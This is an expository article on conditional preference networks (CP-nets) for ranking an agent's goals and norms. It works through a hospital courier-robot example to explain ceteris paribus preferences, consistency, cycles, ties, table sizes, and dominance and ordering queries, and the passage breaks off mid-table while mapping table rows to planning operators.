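# Conditional preference networks for ranking an agent's goals and norms, and planning with them

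## Goals, norms and the choice between numbers and orderings

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, is a diagram that records which value of each variable an agent prefers, given the values of certain other variables, when nothing else changes. Computer scientists designed it for decisions in which an agent (a person, or a program acting for one) cares about several things and cannot have all of them. Such an agent needs to rank the results it could bring about, usually by giving each goal a number and adding the numbers up. CP-nets belong to a family of methods that use only statements about order and leave some results unranked.

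### Outcomes, goals and norms

The designers of a robot that carries medicine around a hospital at night might care about three yes-or-no variables: whether the medicine arrives on time, whether the robot keeps out of the ward where patients sleep, and whether it ends the shift with a charged battery. An outcome is an assignment of values to all the variables, such as "on time, through the ward, battery charged". A goal is a condition the agent should try to bring about, such as delivery on time. A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted, possibly under a condition, such as "between ten at night and six in the morning, stay out of the ward". A hard constraint is a condition that every acceptable plan must meet, such as a load limit of ten kilograms. An outcome is feasible if some acceptable plan can reach it.

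On most nights the robot can satisfy all its goals and norms, but they conflict when the only quick route runs through the ward. As Wellman and Doyle (1991) pointed out in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, a goal only divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not, so it gives no basis for choosing among plans that achieve it, or among the alternatives when no plan does. Norms raise the same difficulty. Since an agent cannot follow every norm in a conflicting set, *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) addresses how to decide which norms to keep and which to modify or remove. Designers could instead make every norm a hard constraint, but then a conflict between two of them leaves the robot with no acceptable plan. Ranking the outcomes keeps all the goals and norms in force and lets the robot choose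 the least bad outcome when it cannot satisfy them all.

Keeping constraints and preferences separate is also practical because, as Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2003) observe in *Preference-based Constrained Optimization with CP-nets*, they often come from different people. For example, a manufacturer knows which parts fit together, while a buyer knows which product they would like.

### Better, equal and unranked

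A ≽ B means "A is at least as good as B". The agent strictly prefers A to B (A ≻ B) if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, and is indifferent between them (A ∼ B) if both hold. If neither holds, A and B are incomparable. For example, the robot's designers strictly prefer a punctual delivery with a charged battery to the same delivery with a flat one, and they are indifferent between the left lift and the right. If they have not said how punctuality compares with patients' sleep, then "on time, through the ward" and "late, ward avoided" are incomparable under their stated preferences.

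An unranked pair of outcomes should not be treated as a tie. Suppose the designers have said only that satisfying each of their three variables is better than not satisfying it. Let A be "on time, through the ward, battery flat", let A⁺ be the same outcome with a charged battery, and let B be "late, ward avoided, battery charged". A⁺ is better than A, and B is unranked against both. If B tied with both, A⁺ and A would have to tie with each other, but A⁺ is better. Therefore, no assignment of a single number to each outcome can represent incomparability as equality.

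The distinction is as old as the formal study of preference, which is usually traced to Sören Halldén's 1957 book on the logic of "better". Halldén separated two senses of "equally good", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains. In the positive sense, two things are equally good if whatever is better than one is better than the other, and whatever is worse than one is worse than the other. In the negative sense, they are equally good if neither is better than the other. Only the positive sense matches indifference as defined here.

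Pairs go unranked for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates gaps that reflection would close in exactly one way, gaps that someone could close in several ways, and gaps that nobody can close because the alternatives are too different to compare on a common basis. Its example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids of Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. An ordering does not show which kind of gap it contains, but an agent's designer needs to know, because asking another question may close a gap of the first kind but not one of the last.

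### What a weighted sum assumes

A scalar utility is a single number for each outcome, higher being better. A weighted utility produces that number by adding up one weight per goal or norm:

U(o) = w₁v₁(o) + w₂v₂(o) + … + wₙvₙ(o)

Here vᵢ(o) is 1 if outcome o satisfies the i-th goal or norm and 0 if it does not. Suppose punctuality has a weight of 5, and the ward norm and the battery goal have weights of 3 each. Arriving on time through the ward with a flat battery scores 5. Arriving late with the other two satisfied scores 6, so the robot takes the longer route.

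Researchers still build norm-guided agents this way. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) attaches a weight to each norm and judges a decision by its violation count in the worst situation compatible with it. More specific norms can receive higher weights so that they take precedence over general ones. According to the paper, when several norms interact, someone must choose the weights to reflect the desired priorities. The designers therefore already have an order in mind and must find numbers that reproduce it.

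A weighted sum ranks every pair of outcomes, because for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. It therefore ranks outcomes that trade punctuality against sleep even if the designers have no view on which matters more.

A weighted sum also makes each goal's contribution independent of the others. Wellman and Doyle give an example where this fails. Someone prefers to wear a raincoat when out in the rain and not to wear one when it is dry. In a weighted sum, putting on the coat changes the total by the same amount in either weather, so that amount would have to be both positive and negative. The usual repair is to redefine the variables, for instance by scoring "not in the rain, or wearing a coat" as one item, or by using the underlying goal of staying dry. Either works, but only if somebody has noticed the interaction.

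Lastly, the weights determine how goals and norms trade off against each other. If punctuality has a weight of 5 and the ward norm and the battery have weights of 3 each, those two together outweigh punctuality. If they have weights of 2 each, they do not, and the robot drives through the ward. In both cases punctuality matters most and the other two matter equally, so a designer who knows only that much has no reason to choose one set of weights over the other, even though the choice changes what the robot does.

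### Order and size

Preference information is ordinal if it covers only which outcomes are better than others, and cardinal if it also covers by how much. Temperature in degrees Celsius is cardinal in this sense because the gap between 41 and 43 degrees equals the gap between 27 and 29. The gaps between ordinal utilities have no such meaning. Doyle and Wellman (1994) note in *Representing Preferences as Ceteris Paribus Comparatives* that any increasing transformation of an ordinal utility function represents the same order, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 are equivalent to scores of 900, 2 and 1.

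When every action has one known result, an agent needs only a ranking of outcomes. It takes the action whose outcome ranks highest, and changing the numbers assigned to outcomes doesn't affect that choice if their order stays the same. Abbas (2010), in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*, treats a function that only ranks outcomes as sufficient for deterministic decisions. When results are uncertain, the agent averages over the values of possible outcomes, so the differences between those values also matter.

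Stretching the totals, for example by squaring them when all are positive, doesn't change the robot's choice, but squaring the weights inside them can reverse it. Under certainty, then, weights require cardinal information to answer an ordinal question, and the case for avoiding them rests largely on how hard that information is to obtain. Boutilier and colleagues argued in 2003 that people find it hard to assess their preferences in numbers and are more comfortable ranking alternatives. They allowed that the effort may be worthwhile where uncertainty is central and an analyst can sit down with the decision maker, as in major medical or business decisions. They contrasted this with an online shop, where uncertainty isn't central and no analyst is available. The designers of a hospital robot fall between these cases. They may have months to tune weights, and for them the objection that weights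 settle questions nobody has considered is stronger than the objection that weights are tiring to supply.

### Other things being equal

Even if only the order of outcomes matters, writing out the full order is impractical because there are too many outcomes. Twenty yes-or-no variables give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, outcomes, and even an ideal sorting method would need more than 19 million pairwise comparisons to rank them. Each comparison would also be awkward, since it sets one complete list of twenty values against another. Designers therefore need statements that each cover many outcomes.

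Everyday statements such as "high pay is better than low pay" are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose this one means that every well-paid job is at least as good as every badly paid one, and that "short hours are better than long hours" works the same way. The first statement then implies that a well-paid job with long hours is at least as good as a badly paid job with short hours, and the second implies the reverse. The two jobs must tie, so someone who accepts both statements cannot consistently prefer the better-paid job. Doyle and Wellman prove that, on this reading, all outcomes fall into three levels: those that satisfy every goal, those that satisfy none, and all the others, which tie. An agent that cannot meet all its goals is nearly always choosing among these tied outcomes.

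Philosophers had already found the better reading, which is preference *ceteris paribus*, or "other things being equal". The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson opened *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996) with a conversation in which he told his wife, "A round table is better than a square one." He meant that a round table is better than a square one similar to it in height, wood, finish and price, not that any round table is better than any square one.

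Georg Henrik von Wright included the idea in *The Logic of Preference* in 1963, as a rule called amplification. A preference for p over q must hold both when an unrelated condition r is true in both alternatives and when it is false in both. In *Everything else being equal*, van Benthem, Roy and Girard (2007) illustrate the rule with rainwear. A person who would rather lose an umbrella than a raincoat might change their mind if keeping the raincoat also meant losing their boots. The rule excludes that comparison because the person keeps the boots in only one of the two outcomes.

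The same authors distinguish "all else being equal" from "all else being normal". Someone who prefers red wine to white does not prefer poisoned red to wholesome white. On the normality reading, the poison is an exception that defeats the general preference. On the equality reading, which CP-nets adopt, the statement does not apply because the two glasses differ in more than colour. The equality reading is easier to compute with because it needs no account of what is normal, but it makes each statement weaker. Even so, with twenty yes-or-no variables, one unconditional statement about one of them ranks 524,288 pairs of outcomes.

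### Preferential independence

Such a statement is true only if the preference really does hold whatever the other variables are doing. Decision theory has an exact name for this. Divide the variables into a set X and the remainder Y. Then X is preferentially independent of Y if, for all assignments x₁ and x₂ to X and all assignments y₁ and y₂ to Y,

x₁y₁ ≽ x₂y₁ if and only if x₁y₂ ≽ x₂y₂.

In words, the ranking of the values of X, with everything else fixed, is the same wherever everything else is fixed. Often this holds only once some further variables have settled values. Divide the variables into three non-empty sets X, Y and Z. Then X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given the assignment z to Z if, for all such x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂,

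x₁y₁z ≽ x₂y₁z if and only if x₁y₂z ≽ x₂y₂z.

If this is true for every z, X is conditionally preferentially independent of Y given Z. Wellman and Doyle's raincoat example, which has a third variable for whether the wearer's dog has fleas, shows both kinds of independence. The preference for a dog without fleas is independent of coat and weather together. The preference for wearing the coat depends on the weather, but given the weather, it does not depend on whether the dog has fleas.

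Additive weights require further assumptions. The standard one is mutual preferential independence, under which every subset of the variables is preferentially independent of the rest. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points to published applications that cite this condition to justify an additive function without mentioning the related assumptions about strength of preference. Independence also does not always guarantee that suitable weights exist. Gonzales, a computer scientist, notes that the standard theorems also assume solvability, which means roughly that an adjustment to one variable can exactly offset a change in another. That assumption rules out applications in which some variables are discrete, such as a norm that an agent either keeps or breaks.

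Ceteris paribus preferences require less information than numerical weights, but they can leave some outcomes unranked. Suppose a₁ is better than a₂ and b₁ is better than b₂, each independently of the other. Then a₁b₁ is best and a₂b₂ is worst. If a₁b₁ is not feasible, the agent must choose between a₁b₂ and a₂b₁, and Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues acknowledge in *CP-nets* (2004, online 2011) that the separate preferences do not settle this choice. The robot outside the ward is in this position. A weighted sum would settle the choice, but somebody would have to supply the weights, whereas the ordering leaves it open until somebody states a further preference.

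### From goals to networks

In artificial intelligence, these ideas came together in qualitative decision theory, which Jon Doyle, Michael Wellman, Richmond Thomason and others developed in the 1990s to let programs reason about choices from the partial, general statements that people make. Wellman and Doyle (1991) redefined a goal as a ceteris paribus preference. Under their definition, a condition is a goal if any outcome that satisfies it is at least as good as the outcome that differs only in failing it. They derived a partial order from a set of such goals, in which one outcome ranks at least as high as another if it satisfies every goal that the other satisfies and matches it in everything the goals do not cover. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman turned the approach into a logic in *A Logic of Relative Desire* (1991).

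This scheme did not handle preferences that reverse with circumstances well. With coat, weather and dog as the variables, neither wearing the raincoat nor leaving it at home counts as a goal, because the preference between them depends on the weather. Wellman and Doyle mentioned that one could state goals conditionally, but left the full treatment for elsewhere. In *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (1999, online 2013), Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues made the conditional statement the basic unit and used a graph to record which variables each preference depends on.

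## Writing conditional preferences as a network

To build a CP-net, designers first choose the variables. For each variable, they identify which other variables can change its preferred value, then fill in a table that ranks its values for every combination of those variables' values. Finally, they check that at least one ranking of the outcomes fits all the tables.

### A courier robot

Consider a courier robot in a hospital where one room is off limits to it, although the shortest route runs through that room. Its designers choose three variables with two values each:

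- **Q:** the robot stays out of the restricted room (q) or enters it (q').
- **N:** the robot notifies the staff (n) or stays silent (n').
- **T:** the robot delivers on time (t) or late (t').

Every combination, even an odd one, needs a clear meaning because the tables compare it with others. For example, qn means that the robot stays out but still notifies the staff, which interrupts them unnecessarily.

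The designers then take the variables in turn. Nothing about notification or timing would make them want the robot in the room, so Q has no parents. T has none either, since on time is always better than late. The preferred value of N does depend on another variable. If the robot enters the room, the staff should know, and if it stays out, it should not bother them. Q is therefore a parent of N, and the designers draw an arrow from Q to N. Each table needs one row for every combination of the parents' values:

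| Variable | Parent | When | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | none | always | q over q' |
| N | Q | q | n' over n |
| N | Q | q' | n over n' |
| T | none | always | t over t' |

The picture resembles a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities given its parents. However, *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) points out that the arrows in graphs such as CP-nets stand for dependence between preferences, whereas the arrows in its own graphs are causal. Taking the short cut through the room may well cause the robot to arrive on time, but there is no arrow from Q to T, because on time is better than late whether or not the robot enters the room.

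A filled-in table also shows whether the designers listed an unnecessary parent. Allen, Goldsmith and colleagues (2017), in *Uniform Random Generation and Dominance Testing for CP-Nets*, call a table degenerate if changing the value of one of its listed parents never changes the preference. If the designers had listed T as a second parent of N, N's table would have had four rows, and the rows for "on time" would have matched those for "late". They could then delete the arrow from T, halving the table without changing the ordering.

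### From tables to an ordering

A CP-net over variables X₁, …, Xₙ is a directed graph whose nodes are the variables, with a conditional preference table for each node. Let U be the set of parents of Xᵢ. The table for Xᵢ gives a total order on the values of Xᵢ for every assignment u of values to U. By choosing U, the designers assert that Xᵢ is conditionally preferentially independent of the remaining variables given U.

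Let Y be those remaining variables. A ranking ≻ of the outcomes satisfies the row for u if, whenever that row places value x₁ above value x₂,

u x₁ y ≻ u x₂ y for every assignment y to Y.

A ranking satisfies the network if it satisfies every row of every table. The network is satisfiable, or consistent, if at least one ranking satisfies it. One outcome dominates another if it is higher in every ranking that satisfies the network.

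The induced preference graph represents these requirements with a node for each outcome and an arrow for each improving flip, from the worse outcome to the better one. The robot's four rows produce a graph with eight outcomes and twelve arrows. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) states that a ranking satisfies a network exactly when it is a topological sort of this graph, meaning that it respects the direction of every arrow. Therefore, if a path of arrows leads from one outcome to another, the second dominates the first.

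Leave T aside for a moment. The tables for Q and N give three comparisons:

1. Given q, n' is better than n, so qn' ≻ qn.
2. With n fixed, q is better than q', so qn ≻ q'n.
3. Given q', n is better than n', so q'n ≻ q'n'.

Together these produce a complete order:

qn' ≻ qn ≻ q'n ≻ q'n'

The best outcome is to stay out and not notify the staff. The second best is to stay out but notify them needlessly, the third is to enter and notify them, and the worst is to enter without notifying them.

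Adding T doubles the number of outcomes to eight, and the network ranks 22 of their 28 pairs. In each of the other six, the outcome that is higher in the order on Q and N is late, while the other is on time. For example, qn't' (stay out, silent, late) and q'nt (enter, notify, on time) are incomparable. The outcomes qn't' and qnt are also incomparable. The robot stays out in both, and the choice is between a late delivery and a needless notification. Fourteen strict rankings of the eight outcomes satisfy the network, and they differ only in how they order these six pairs.

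### Why a parent outranks its child

The two middle outcomes on Q and N each violate one row. In qn, the robot notifies the staff when it should have stayed silent, and in q'n, it enters the room when it should have stayed out. The network ranks qn higher, so violating the preference about the room is worse than violating the one about notification, although the designers never compared the two. Boutilier and colleagues derived an order of the same shape in 1999 and called the result somewhat surprising.

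The priority comes from Q's row, which places q above q' whatever the value of N. Moving from qn to q'n makes Q worse, but a different row of N's table then applies, so n changes from the less preferred value to the preferred one. Q's row still ranks qn above q'n. A weighted sum would make this priority explicit. Suppose staying out has a positive weight w₁, and notifying the staff exactly when the robot has entered has a positive weight w₂. The four outcomes, in the network's order, score w₁ + w₂, w₁, w₂ and 0. The scores match that order only if w₁ is larger than w₂.

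Kaci and Prade (2008), in *Mastering the Processing of Preferences by Using Symbolic Priorities in Possibilistic Logic*, object that the ceteris paribus reading favours parents "quite arbitrarily". They propose starting more cautiously, ranking one outcome above another only if the preferences it violates are a proper subset of those the other violates. On Q and N, this rule leaves qn unranked against both q'n and q'n'. Any further ranking requires an explicit statement about priority. *CP-nets, π-pref nets, and Pareto dominance* (2019) later proved that CP-nets keep every ranking the subset rule gives. CP-nets also add rankings that the rule leaves open.

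The charge of arbitrariness is only partly fair, because anyone who accepts Q's row in its exact sense has accepted that qn is better than q'n. But people may not mean it in that sense. A designer who says "staying out is better than going in" may be picturing a robot that notifies the staff correctly in both cases, and so comparing qn' with q'n without considering qn. It is therefore worth asking the designers whether they would rather have a needless notification or an entry that the staff know about. If they choose the entry, Q's row is wrong and the preferred value of Q depends on N.

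The priority has limits of its own. Suppose the designers add a record of notifications as a child of N, preferring a record if the robot notifies and no record if it stays silent. Compare two outcomes:

- The robot enters, notifies the staff and makes a record, which violates only the preference about the room.
- The robot stays out, notifies the staff for no reason and makes no record, which violates the preferences about notification and about the record.

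The network leaves this pair unranked. Boutilier and colleagues explain that one violation higher up is worse than one lower down, but that two or more lower violations may or may not be worse than a single higher one. Ben Amor, Dubois and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical models for preference representation*, add that this priority does not always extend to later generations. A CP-net does not always determine whether violating the preferences for two children is worse than violating those for one child and one grandchild.

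Designers also have little control over where the priority applies, because every arrow imposes it and they cannot state it without an arrow. Ben Amor and colleagues give the order ab ≻ ab' ≻ a'b ≻ a'b', in which a is always better than a', b is always better than b', and A matters more than B. No CP-net can express this order. Neither variable's preferred value depends on the other, so there is no arrow between them, and without one ab' and a'b are incomparable. The robot's designers have the same problem with the room and the delivery time. Ben Amor and colleagues observe that an extended language with explicit statements of importance can add such a missing priority but cannot reverse a parent's priority, because stating that the child matters more would make the network inconsistent.

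### Why acyclic networks always work

A network is acyclic if no path of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Boutilier and colleagues proved in 2004 that every acyclic network is satisfiable. If the designers find no cycle among the variables, they don't need to check the tables for contradictions.

The proof builds a satisfying ranking by induction on the number of variables. With one variable, its table is already a ranking. With more, the argument runs as follows:

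1. Pick a variable X with no parents. An acyclic graph always has one.
2. For each value of X, fix X at that value, delete it from the network, and keep only the matching rows in its children's tables. The result is a smaller acyclic network.
3. By the induction hypothesis, some ranking satisfies each smaller network.
4. Stack these rankings in blocks, with every outcome that has the best value of X at the top, then every outcome with the second-best value, and so on.

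The stacked ranking satisfies X's table because the blocks follow that table's order. It satisfies the other tables because each of their rows compares outcomes with the same value of X, which lie in the same block.

This construction shows that a ranking exists, but it adds preferences that the designers never stated. Starting with Q puts every outcome in which the robot stays out above every outcome in which it enters, so qn't' ranks above q'nt. Starting with T puts every punctual outcome first, so q'nt ranks above qn't'. Both rankings satisfy the network, which confirms that the two outcomes are incomparable.

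### When variables depend on each other

Suppose the robot's designers answer the earlier question by saying they prefer a notified entry to a needless notification. Q's table must now depend on N. Given n, the designers prefer q' to q, and given n', they prefer q to q'. N's table still depends on Q, so the graph contains a cycle.

This network is consistent. Both qn' and q'n, in which notification matches entry, are better than both qn and q'n', in which it does not. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives an everyday example with the same structure. A diner prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and prefers red wine if the food is meat and white wine if it is fish. No acyclic network gives the same preferences, because it would need at least one variable with an unconditional preference, and the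 diner's preferences for food and wine are both conditional.

Now suppose that a different team fills in Q's table. It reasons that staff who receive a notification will come to the room and get in the robot's way, so the robot should stay out if it has notified them and may go in if it has not. Both rows of Q's table are now reversed, while N's table is unchanged. Each step below is an improving flip:

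- From qn to qn', because silence is better when the robot stays out.
- From qn' to q'n', because entering is better when the robot is silent.
- From q'n' to q'n, because notifying is better when the robot enters.
- From q'n to qn, because staying out is better when the robot has notified the staff.

The sequence ends where it began, so qn would have to be better than itself and no ranking satisfies the network. Yet both tables are complete and neither contains a contradiction. Goldsmith and colleagues call such tables locally consistent, and use a network of this form to show that local consistency does not guarantee that a satisfying ranking exists. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) gives a three-variable case in which a consistent and an inconsistent network differ in a single table. When the variables form a cycle,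 designers also have to look for cycles among the outcomes, which can take a great deal of computation in a large network.

Researchers disagree about how often cyclic networks are needed. In 2004, Boutilier and colleagues reported that natural examples were hard to construct in many domains. They argued that a cycle makes all its variables equally important, which is unusual. They made an exception for web pages, where the best way to show each item can depend on how its neighbours appear. Goldsmith and colleagues take the diner as evidence that acyclic networks cannot represent some simple human preferences. The disagreement matters less when a cycle has few variables, because designers can often remove it by merging them.

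For the robot, Q and N become a single variable with the values qn', qn, q'n and q'n', and the designers rank those four values in one row. They might choose

qn' ≻ q'n ≻ qn ≻ q'n'.

In this order, a notified entry is better than a needless notification, and staying out quietly is better than either. Separate tables for Q and N cannot produce this order. The cyclic network leaves qn' and q'n incomparable, and the original acyclic network puts qn above q'n. Merging Q and N does not settle the dispute between the two teams, but it reduces the dispute to how four concrete outcomes should be ranked.

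Merging k yes-or-no variables creates one variable with 2ᵏ values. A merged group of five therefore has 32 values to rank, and any child of the group may need 32 rows. For this reason, Boutilier and colleagues do not regard merging as a general solution.

### When two values are equally good

Allowing ties in the tables can make even an acyclic network inconsistent. In the 2004 paper's example, A is the parent of B. The user is indifferent between a and a', prefers b to b' given a, and prefers b' to b given a'. The tables then imply

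ab ≻ ab' ∼ a'b' ≻ a'b ∼ ab,

so ab would have to be better than itself.

The robot's designers could easily make this mistake if the hospital lifted the restriction on the room. They might replace q ≻ q' with q ∼ q' and leave N's table alone, which would give qn' ≻ qn ∼ q'n ≻ q'n' ∼ qn', the same contradiction. Under the ceteris paribus reading, q ∼ q' means that entering and staying out are equally good when N is fixed at n and also when it is fixed at n'. That cannot be true of someone who wants a notification only when the robot enters. Such a person more likely means that qn' and q'n are equally good, but these outcomes differ in both variables.

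According to Boutilier and colleagues, indifference between two values of a parent is safe if each child's table contains the same order for both values whenever the child's other parents stay the same. For the robot, q ∼ q' would be safe if silence were better whether or not the robot entered. If the condition fails, the designers can merge Q and N into one variable and record qn' ∼ q'n directly.

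Another repair is to leave q and q' unranked, which allows no flips between them, whereas indifference allows flips in both directions. The robot's tables then give only qn' ≻ qn and q'n ≻ q'n', and the contradiction disappears. But the other four pairs on Q and N become incomparable, including qn' and q'n', although the designers surely think that staying out in silence is better than entering in silence. Merging keeps that preference, so it is the better repair when the designers have a view about the combinations, while leaving q and q' unranked suits designers who have not yet formed one.

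This problem also affects some attempts to encode norms, because they rely on ties. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020), for example, uses a version of CP-nets that allows indifference.

### How large the tables become

A CP-net saves effort only if most variables have few parents. With twenty yes-or-no variables and at most two parents each, no table has more than 2² = 4 rows, so the whole network needs at most 80. The exact limit for an acyclic network is slightly lower. Alanazi and colleagues prove that n variables with m values each and at most k parents need no more than

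(n − k)mᵏ + (mᵏ − 1)/(m − 1)

rows. Here n is 20, k is 2 and m is 2, which gives 72 + 3 = 75. The limit is below 80 because an acyclic network must contain a variable with no parents and another with at most one. The designers therefore make at most 75 judgements, each between two values of one variable, about a space of more than a million outcomes. A weighted sum over the same variables would need only twenty numbers, but it could not express the conditional preferences.

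The number of rows in a table is the product of the numbers of values that its parents can take, so every additional yes-or-no parent doubles it. A variable with ten such parents needs 1,024 rows. Without a limit on the number of parents, a network of twenty yes-or-no variables can need 1,048,575 rows, one fewer than the number of outcomes, so it saves almost nothing. Allen and colleagues note that researchers usually cap the number of parents at a small constant for this reason. Having more values per variable also increases the size. With three values each and at most two parents, twenty variables can need 166 rows, and each row must order three values.

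Sometimes a table is large only because it lists every case separately. Suppose a hospital had ten restricted rooms and the robot should notify the staff whenever it entered any of them. A full table for notification would have 1,024 rows, but two rules would be enough: notify if the robot has entered at least one restricted room, and otherwise stay silent. Goldsmith and colleagues define CP-nets through rules with logical conditions like these, which can be exponentially shorter than full tables. Boutilier and colleagues use the same shorthand for a medical record that rearranges itself on screen. Whether to show one graph depends on a CT scan with six display options and an X-ray with three, and two conditions replace the eighteen rows of a full table. Designers who write rules must check that they cover every case and never contradict each other, which is easy to see in a full table.

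## Finding the best outcome and comparing two outcomes

Once the tables are filled in, an agent can use them to find the best outcome, to check whether it may list one outcome above another, or to check whether one outcome dominates another. These tasks differ greatly in difficulty. Finding the best of a million outcomes takes one table look-up per variable, while checking whether one outcome dominates another can amount to solving a planning problem. A weighted utility avoids this difficulty because the agent can compare two outcomes by adding up their totals.

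### The best outcome

For acyclic networks, Boutilier and colleagues find the best outcome with the forward sweep. It visits parents before their children and gives each variable the value its table ranks highest, given the values already chosen for its parents. For the courier robot, the sweep sets Q to q, then N to n' because the robot is staying out, and then T to t. The result is qn't (stay out, stay silent, deliver on time). The sweep visits each variable once and reads one row of its table, so the running time grows linearly with the number of variables.

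This outcome dominates every other outcome because a series of improving flips leads to it from each of them. We can start from any other outcome and go through the variables in the same order, changing each one to its best value given its parents' current values. Each change is an improving flip, and a variable that already has its best value stays as it is. At the end, every variable has its best value given its parents, and the outcome the sweep finds is the only one with this property.

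The sweep also works when some values are already fixed. If the robot is already in the restricted room, its designers fix Q at q', and the sweep returns q'nt, in which the robot notifies the staff and delivers on time. Boutilier and colleagues use this in the medical record that rearranges itself on screen. With nothing fixed, the program follows the physician's preferences, hiding the CT scan and showing the X-ray divided into segments. When a reader zooms in on one part of the scan, the program fixes that choice and sweeps again. It then shows the X-ray without segments and the physician's notes in summary.

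If the designers leave some rows blank or allow ties, several outcomes may be undominated. The sweep then branches wherever a variable has more than one top value. Finding each further outcome takes only one more linear pass, but there can be very many. For example, if every table is blank, all 2ⁿ outcomes of n yes-or-no variables are undominated.

*Probabilistic Conditional Preference Networks* (Bigot, Fargier and colleagues, 2013) extends the idea to preferences that are uncertain or differ between people. It attaches a probability to each row, and the probability that an outcome is best is the product of the probabilities of the rows it relies on. Suppose nine of ten designers prefer q to q', eight prefer silence when the robot stays out, and all ten prefer a punctual delivery. The probability that qn't is best is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.72. This is an approximation because it treats the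 rows as independent. The actual number of designers for whom qn't is best must be seven or eight.

### Placing one outcome above another

To present feasible outcomes to a person in a sensible order, an agent only needs to avoid placing an outcome above one that dominates it. It does not need to prove that each outcome is better than the next. An ordering query tests whether outcome o may go above outcome o', and the answer is yes unless o' dominates o.

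Boutilier and colleagues give a quick test for acyclic networks. A variable's ancestors are its parents, their parents and so on. The test looks for a variable X that meets two conditions:

- The two outcomes agree on all of X's ancestors.
- Given those shared values, o has a better value of X than o' does.

If such a variable exists, o may go above o'. This follows from the stacked ranking used to prove that acyclic networks are satisfiable. If we build that ranking by taking X's ancestors first and X next, the two outcomes stay in the same block until we reach X, which puts o in a higher block than o'. The resulting ranking satisfies the network and places o above o', so o' cannot dominate o.

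The outcomes qn't' (stay out, silent, late) and q'nt (enter, notify, on time) differ on all three variables, but N does not count because they disagree on its parent, Q. Q has no ancestors and its preferred value is in qn't', so qn't' may be ranked above q'nt. T also has no ancestors, but its preferred value is in q'nt, so the reverse order is also allowed. Neither outcome can therefore dominate the other, and a single pass through the variables is enough to prove them incomparable. The test identifies all six incomparable pairs in the robot's three-variable network this way.

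On other networks the test can miss some allowed orderings. For example, we can add the previous section's record of notifications as R, a child of N, with r (a record) preferred given n and r' (no record) preferred given n'. As before, q'nr (enter, notify, record) and qnr' (stay out, notify needlessly, no record) are incomparable if they are equal on T. Only Q can be used in the test, because the outcomes agree on N and differ on an ancestor of R. The test therefore confirms that qnr' may go above q'nr but does not confirm the reverse order, which is also allowed. A positive result is always correct, but failing to find a suitable variable does not show that an order is ruled out.

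For any two different outcomes, the test gives a yes in at least one direction, which is enough for sorting. A list can be sorted by comparing every pair and, whenever the test allows only one order, using that order. Boutilier and colleagues prove that these one-way results never form a cycle. If they did, there would be an earliest variable, with parents before children, on which the outcomes in the cycle are not all equal. The outcomes all agree on its ancestors, so each step down the cycle either leaves this variable alone or makes it worse, and it could never return to its starting value.

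Sorting m outcomes over n variables this way takes time O(nm²), so the number of steps grows no faster than n times the square of m. For 100 outcomes over 20 variables, there are 4,950 pairs and at most 99,000 checks of a variable. A weighted utility would be faster, since it needs only 100 totals and an ordinary sort. The CP-net method still takes a modest amount of computation, and it doesn't require anyone to supply weights.

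The sorted list puts every outcome in order, including those that the designers' stated preferences leave incomparable. An agent may use the list to decide what to show first, but not as evidence that each item is better than the next. The linear-time test also assumes complete tables without ties. Boutilier and colleagues conjecture that ordering queries become hard when tables have ties or blank rows.

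### Proving that one outcome dominates another

A dominance query is the question of whether one outcome dominates another. The standard way to answer it is to look for a sequence of improving flips from the supposedly worse outcome to the supposedly better one.

Such a sequence is a path in the induced preference graph, so finding one proves dominance. The method is also complete for acyclic networks, meaning that if no sequence exists, there is no dominance. Suppose no sequence leads from o to o'. Add an arrow from o' to o to the induced preference graph, as though o were better. This creates no cycle, because a cycle would require an existing path from o to o'. The enlarged graph can therefore be sorted into a ranking that respects every arrow. This ranking satisfies the network and puts o above o', so o' does not dominate o.

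For the robot, three improving flips lead from q'nt' (enter, notify, late) to qn't:

1. From q'nt' to qnt', because staying out is better.
2. From qnt' to qn't', because silence is better when the robot stays out.
3. From qn't' to qn't, because on time is better.

Therefore, qn't dominates q'nt'. No sequence of improving flips connects qn't' and q'nt in either direction. Going from qn't' to q'nt would require changing q to q', and going the other way would require changing t to t'. Q and T have no parents, so q is always preferred to q' and t to t', and no improving flip can make either change.

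Not every search is so direct, because a variable may have to change and then change back. Leave T aside and consider the chain in which Q is the parent of N and N is the parent of R. Does qn'r (stay out, silent, but make a record anyway) dominate q'n'r' (enter, silent, no record)? The outcomes have the same value of N, so it seems natural to improve Q and leave N alone. But this leads to qn'r', the best outcome of all, from which no improving flip remains. The sequence that works is longer:

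1. From q'n'r' to q'nr', because the robot should notify the staff when it enters.
2. From q'nr' to q'nr, because it should record a notification.
3. From q'nr to qnr, because staying out is better.
4. From qnr to qn'r, because silence is better when the robot stays out.

N changes twice, although it starts and ends at n'. A search procedure has to find such detours and order the flips to avoid dead ends.

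### Comparison as planning

Boutilier and colleagues make the resemblance to planning exact. In the classical planning language STRIPS, an operator has preconditions that must hold before it applies and effects that say what it changes. A table row that ranks d values under the parent assignment u,

u: x₁ ≻ x₂ ≻ … ≻ x_d,

becomes d − 1 operators. Each one requires u and some value xᵢ other than the best, and replaces xᵢ with the next better value, xᵢ₋₁. The robot's four rows each rank two values, so each becomes one operator:

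| Table row | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| q over q' | q' | q' becomes q |
| given q, n' over n | q and n | n becomes n' |
| given q', n over n' | q' and n' | n' becomes n |
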